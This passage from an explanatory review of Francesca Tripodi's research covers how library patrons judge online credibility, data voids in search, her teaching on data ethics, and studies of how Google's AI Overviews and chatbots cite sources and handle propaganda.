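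In one task, patrons had about five minutes to judge a website on the minimum wage. It belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, whose staff work for a public affairs firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Patrons could look elsewhere online, but most stayed on the site and read its "About" page or judged its appearance. They often decided it was credible, even if they disagreed with it and wanted a higher minimum wage. Professional fact-checkers instead leave an unfamiliar page quickly and open new tabs to find out who is behind it, a habit called lateral reading.

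Patrons also relied too much on web addresses to judge credibility. One trusted a page over Wikipedia because its address ended in .edu, but the page was a student's paper that a teacher had uploaded. Another said they completely distrusted the government, then took a .gov address as a sign of credibility. People who depended on the library for internet access and people who had dropped in to pick up a book had much the same habits.

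The researchers tried out a short training video by Retro Report, a documentary news organization, about a woman who became known online as "Auntie Christ" for suing her nephew over a hug that injured her. The lawsuit was a formality to get an insurer to pay her medical bills. The video advises people who see something sensational to stop, open a new tab and search for the source or the claim, a practice called "lateral reading." Patrons found the phrase useful but insisted that they already read this way, although they had just shown that they did not.

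The researchers showed patrons the video after the search tasks, and only when there was time, so they could not measure whether it helped. The evidence that people can learn lateral reading comes mainly from earlier studies of school and college students.

Tripodi's other work suggests that the video's advice carries a risk, because searching for a claim in its promoters' own words can lead people to a data void. A lesson for library patrons should probably emphasize the source more and warn against copying the claim's wording.

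The librarians worried more about arguments. One said asking patrons why they searched as they did could leave him "knee deep in the mud of ideology". Several also said their training was out of date. Tripodi and colleagues therefore recommend training librarians to teach search methods, so they don't have to judge particular political claims.

A 2021 award from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, supported the video. The award was for adapting and expanding existing educational programs on trustworthy information. The paper contains no statement that it also paid for the Montana fieldwork. The researchers later made a 45-minute course on searching with a phone, since many patrons relied on their phones for internet access. They also made a game called *Bad Influence*, in which the player helps a social media influencer who keeps posting falsehoods.

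### Spotting data voids as they form

Tripodi would also like to catch manipulation before many people search for a phrase, which requires knowing where public attention is going. A recent project with four co-authors, *WikiReddit* (Gildersleve, Beers and colleagues, 2025), provides data on this. The dataset covers mentions of Wikipedia on Reddit, a large discussion site, from 2020 to 2023. It includes about 336,000 posts and 10.2 million comments, with links to 1.26 million different articles, but leaves out private and adult forums. For each linked article, it also has daily page views and a record of edits for the ten days before and after the link appeared.

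On the day a Reddit user linked to a Wikipedia article, its page views were 45% higher than in the week before. Over the following week they were still 5% or 6% higher. The increase that day was the same for posts and comments, although posts usually reach more people. Gildersleve and colleagues conclude that much of the increase probably comes from outside events, such as a news story that sends people to both sites. They do not claim that Reddit causes the extra traffic. Editing changed much less. Articles linked in posts got on average about half an edit more that day, and slightly fewer edits than before over the following week.

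The dataset could help researchers study how attention moves around a breaking story, but it can't serve as an early warning. It ends in 2023 and counts page views by the day, while the campaign after the Sutherland Springs shooting took only hours. It also misses screenshots of Wikipedia, which people can share without a link.

Tripodi described a more direct approach in her 2024 talk. She and other scholars in the Search Prompt Integrity and Learning Lab were investigating whether Wikipedia's tags for vandalism and disputed phrases could reveal data voids as they form. A sudden dispute over the wording of an obscure article might show that somebody is trying to establish a phrase. She wanted a dashboard that would alert librarians, journalists and technologists in time for them to publish better information. It is unclear whether the group built it.

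## What is her role now, and what does she say about AI?

Tripodi is an associate professor at UNC's School of Data and Information Sciences (SDIS), which opened on July 1, 2026. The university formed it by merging the School of Information and Library Science (SILS), where she had taught since 2020, with the School of Data Science and Society, founded in 2022. Before the merger, while on the SILS faculty, she also developed core course content for the other school's Master of Applied Data Science and was lead faculty in that degree, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Collaboration is key for Carolina's newest school*. Both schools' degree programs continue at SDIS.

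Tripodi is listed as an associate professor in UNC-Chapel Hill's catalog entry for its new School of Data and Information Sciences (SDIS), which is the best guide to her current rank. Data & Society's profile lists her as an assistant professor, and an old SILS profile gives her title only as "professor." She is also a principal investigator at CITAP, which the catalog now places within SDIS, and an affiliate of Data & Society.

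### Teaching ethics to data scientists

UNC's provost, Magnus Egerstedt, said in *Carolina's School of Data and Information Sciences launches* that the school should educate people who are "technically skilled, ethically grounded". Tripodi designed the ethics course for the applied data science degree, "Governance, Bias, and Ethics in Data Science and AI". She told Endeavors that she began by asking faculty at other information schools for their syllabi, to see where they overlapped and what they left out. She also drew on *Data Feminism*, by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein.

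The course covers deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results. It also covers Buddhist, Confucian, Islamic and Hindu thought, because Tripodi rejects the idea that ethics is purely Western. Students then apply these frameworks to privacy and to bias in fields such as policing, employment and health care. She warns them that the frameworks often conflict and that they will have to keep returning to ethical questions as they work.

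One of her examples is an AI system that detects cancer. She supports that goal, but developers have to train such a system on medical data, often from people who died of the disease. She compares this with the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells became one of the most important cell lines in medical research although she never consented to their use. Tripodi asks whether developers are getting data from places with laxer consent procedures, or from countries whose citizens have fewer rights over it.

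She also applies the Hippocratic oath, the ethical code of doctors, to data science. She says people tend to think of mathematics as objective, but those who can do it hold power over the many who can't, so they should consider how to do the most good and the least harm. The comparison is limited because doctors can lose their license for doing serious harm, while data scientists don't need one, and an employer can replace a data scientist who refuses a harmful project. Tripodi presents the oath as a way of thinking and does not propose a body to enforce it.

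Another of her courses, Misinformation and Society, is closer to her own research. In UNC-Chapel Hill's *Francesca Tripodi explores trust and information*, she says students interview a classmate about the stories they grew up with, which is a simple way to look for deep stories. For the midterm, they write about a lie that helped someone keep power but that people don't usually consider disinformation. Past students have chosen body image and the food pyramid.

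In the same article, she advises everyone else to treat it as a red flag when someone they trust has never heard of what they are talking about, because they may be looking at material that circulates only within a small group. She admits that such material can still be true, and that it sometimes stays obscure because more powerful people shut it down, as happened to some of the students she studied on Yik Yak.

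### Neither miracle nor catastrophe

When Endeavors asked about people who see AI as either a miraculous tool or an existential threat, Tripodi compared AI to the light bulb. Electric light let people read after dark and get more done, but they also slept less and spent more time indoors. She expects AI to land "somewhere in the middle" and wants people to experiment with it before judging it. She has found it useful herself. After years of making her own camping checklists and forgetting something, she got one from ChatGPT in seconds.

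The light bulb is a good comparison for the side effects of a tool that people control. It isn't an answer to those who call AI an existential threat, since many of them fear systems that people can't control. In this interview and her 2024 conference talk, Tripodi did not discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

She is more worried about where the money goes. She gave the example of software that decides when a patient sees a doctor. In theory it removes the prejudices of the people who would otherwise decide, but its training data may contain the same prejudices. She says staff can't really override it when their experience leads them to disagree. She thinks companies market such systems as neutral when the real purpose is to cut costs, and that the cuts fall on people. For every task that society automates, she asks whether it could invest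 in people instead. She named no product or study, so her claim about overriding the software is hard to check, and it probably isn't true of every hospital.

In general terms, she calls for companies to develop AI with integrity and caution instead of rushing to make money from it. She thinks universities should teach students to use these tools responsibly and help improve them. She also wants governments to pass real legislation on data privacy and governance, and was disappointed that the United States still lacked such laws.

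She was especially concerned about the federal budget bill then before Congress, which she said would take away states' ability to regulate data. She seems to have meant a provision on AI. The House version, passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1, about a week after the interview appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and the bill became law without it. But in December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

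### Do AI systems amplify Wikipedia's gaps?

Tripodi's most specific claims about AI draw on her research on Wikipedia and search. In a talk published with Moeller, she said that Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia, was one of the largest sources of training material for many language models, the systems behind chatbots. If Wikipedia's editors remove or never write articles about notable women, models trained on Wikipedia will have less information about those women. She told Endeavors that when someone asks ChatGPT to name ten notable scientists, typically only one is a woman. She rejects the suggestion that this may just be accurate, and says that AI amplifies the bias in its data.

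Models plausibly carry Wikipedia's gaps into their answers, but showing that they amplify those gaps requires comparing the answers with the data. One woman in a list of ten scientists is a smaller share than the roughly 18% of English Wikipedia's biographies that were of women when she did her deletion study, but such a list is not a fair sample of biographies. It will favor the most famous names in history, many of them from centuries when few women could become scientists. Models also learn from many other sources, and much of that material may have the same imbalance. A better test would be to ask models for scientists working today in one field and compare the answers with the people who work in it. She made these remarks in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may also answer differently.

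### Where AI summaries get their information

In the 2025 interview, Tripodi also criticized the sources cited in AI summaries, such as the AI Overviews that Google places above its list of links. She said that Anna Beers, a postdoctoral scholar in her lab, was auditing these citations and had found that they often came from free sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* confirms that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in AI Overviews, but they were also the most common in standard results. Pew had a record of every Google search that 900 American adults made in March 2025, and repeated the searches the following month. The three sites supplied 15% of the sources in AI Overviews and 17% of those in standard results. Wikipedia was somewhat more common in AI Overviews, and YouTube in standard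 results. Government sites supplied 6% of the sources in AI Overviews and 2% of those in standard results. Pew recorded at most three sources per overview, so it may have missed some, but its figures suggest that Google was already relying on free sites before it added AI.

The mix may depend on the topic. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026) reports that SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm, analyzed more than 50,000 health searches and found that AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other source. Both hospitals and unqualified people can post videos on YouTube, so the count doesn't measure how accurate the advice was.

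Research also suggests that Google's AI Overviews often draw on sites outside the top search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covered 55,393 trending queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results. Contrary to earlier research, the cited sites were generally more credible than those on the first page. In an earlier study by Elisabeth Kirsten and colleagues, summarized in infoDOCKET's *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), 53% of the cited sites were outside Google's top ten and 27% were outside the top hundred. The two studies used different queries, so the difference in their results may not reflect a change at Google.

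The credibility result counts against the idea that AI Overviews rely on poor sources in general. But it is based on trending queries, and popular subjects usually have plenty of good coverage. Tripodi is mainly concerned with searches about subjects that lack such coverage.

Two other studies give her more support. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* examined questions on topics such as health and money, where a wrong answer can do harm, and found that AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even when the two ranked equally well in the search results. If that holds generally, a propagandist who uses AI to produce pages cheaply may have an advantage. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues found that AI Overviews were significantly less likely to draw on sites that block Google's AI crawler, the program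 that collects pages for its AI products, even though Google had access to the content. So openness seems to affect which sites Google's AI uses, as Tripodi suspected, though this finding is not specific to Wikipedia, Reddit or YouTube.

Beers does not appear to have published the audit's figures for those three sites. The closest thing is her essay *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* (Beers, 2025), which came out the month before the interview and is about partisan groups. She asked Google how many transgender people "detransition", or go back to identifying with the sex they were assigned at birth. According to the summary, the rate was probably low but there was "no definitive consensus". Its only source was a blog post by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, calls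 a hub of pseudoscience.

Beers then tried twenty more queries about the rate of detransition. Google gave a summary for eighteen of them, and every summary cited something that the society sponsored or had sponsored. Restricting Google to academic papers would not have solved the problem, because the first summary cited three peer-reviewed articles and the society had paid the fees that made two of them free to read. A group with money can deliberately exploit the reliance on free sources that Tripodi described, because it can pay to make the research it likes available to an AI system.

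Beers's view that the "no consensus" line is wrong depends on her reading of the medical evidence, but her finding about who paid for the sources does not. Twenty queries on one disputed subject can't show how common the problem is, though. She also notes that the answers are unstable, since "detransition rate" and "detransition rates" returned different percentages from different sources. Working on a larger scale, Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews changed more than other results when the researchers repeated a query or edited it slightly.

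### Data voids in AI search

Tripodi thinks data voids are especially harmful in AI search. Her favorite example is from May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to the American public. People jokingly asked how many rocks they should eat, and the answer was that geologists recommend one small rock a day. The advice came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. No serious source had said how many rocks to eat, so the article was the closest match. Most people would have recognized The Onion's name in a list of links and known it was a joke, but the AI summary presented it as fact.

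Tripodi had made this point on a panel shortly before, as reported in CSMaP's *The Future of Search in the Age of AI* (2024). She said data voids are worse in AI search because its conversational style "just seems more trustworthy".

Beers's essay gives an example of how this can happen. When she searched "is my child trans or confused", two of the eight sources in Google's summary were Christian organizations that oppose letting children identify as transgender. One of them advised parents to find a Christian therapist who would reverse the child's identification. The summary turned this into advice to see a therapist who specializes in gender identity. In Tripodi's terms, Google had removed the source's ideological dialect, and with it the clues a parent could have used to recognize whose advice it was.

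People do seem to stop at the summary. In Pew's data, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source within the summary in only 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than one without (16%). These figures fit Tripodi's view that people trust the summaries, but they don't prove it. Google showed summaries mostly for longer searches and for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may have no reason to read further whether or not they trust the answer.

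NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the best recent test of AI search against deliberate falsehoods. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one worded as if the story were true. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

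The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise, and so did Google's AI Overview. This is encouraging because the question repeated the propagandists' claim, and Tripodi's research on ordinary search shows how easily such wording leads people to pages that agree with it.

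NPR also counted outright failures. A chatbot or summary failed if it did nothing to challenge the false story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. With only 30 questions, small differences could be due to chance. The standard for search engines was generous, since a page with a single good link passed even if nobody would have clicked on it, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive.

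A Google spokesperson objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers NPR called failures contained useful context and links. The queries are rare, but data voids form around terms that few people search for, so a test of common queries would miss them. Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the failed queries NPR had sent it, but someone would have to find and report the next false story in the same way.

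The results should make Tripodi's warning about conversational style more specific, because the chatbots are the most conversational of these tools and they did best. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his expertise, partly because they sometimes assess who is making a claim. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. Someone who only reads the short summary above a list of links gets neither benefit.

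Fluent AI answers can still contain unsupported or false claims. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in AI Overviews. Meta's chatbot told NPR's testers that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

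The words people use still matter. In a Nature study described by NPR, researchers asked AI models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and English. The answers were more positive in Chinese, apparently because the models had learned from state-controlled Chinese media. Tripodi's ideological dialects are differences within one language, but they work in a similar way, because the wording of a question affects which body of writing the answer reflects.

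The evidence supports her argument about data voids better than her remark about style. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. He and others have found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 of the stories in the NPR test, so the chatbots may not do as well on a phrase that nobody has yet written about critically.
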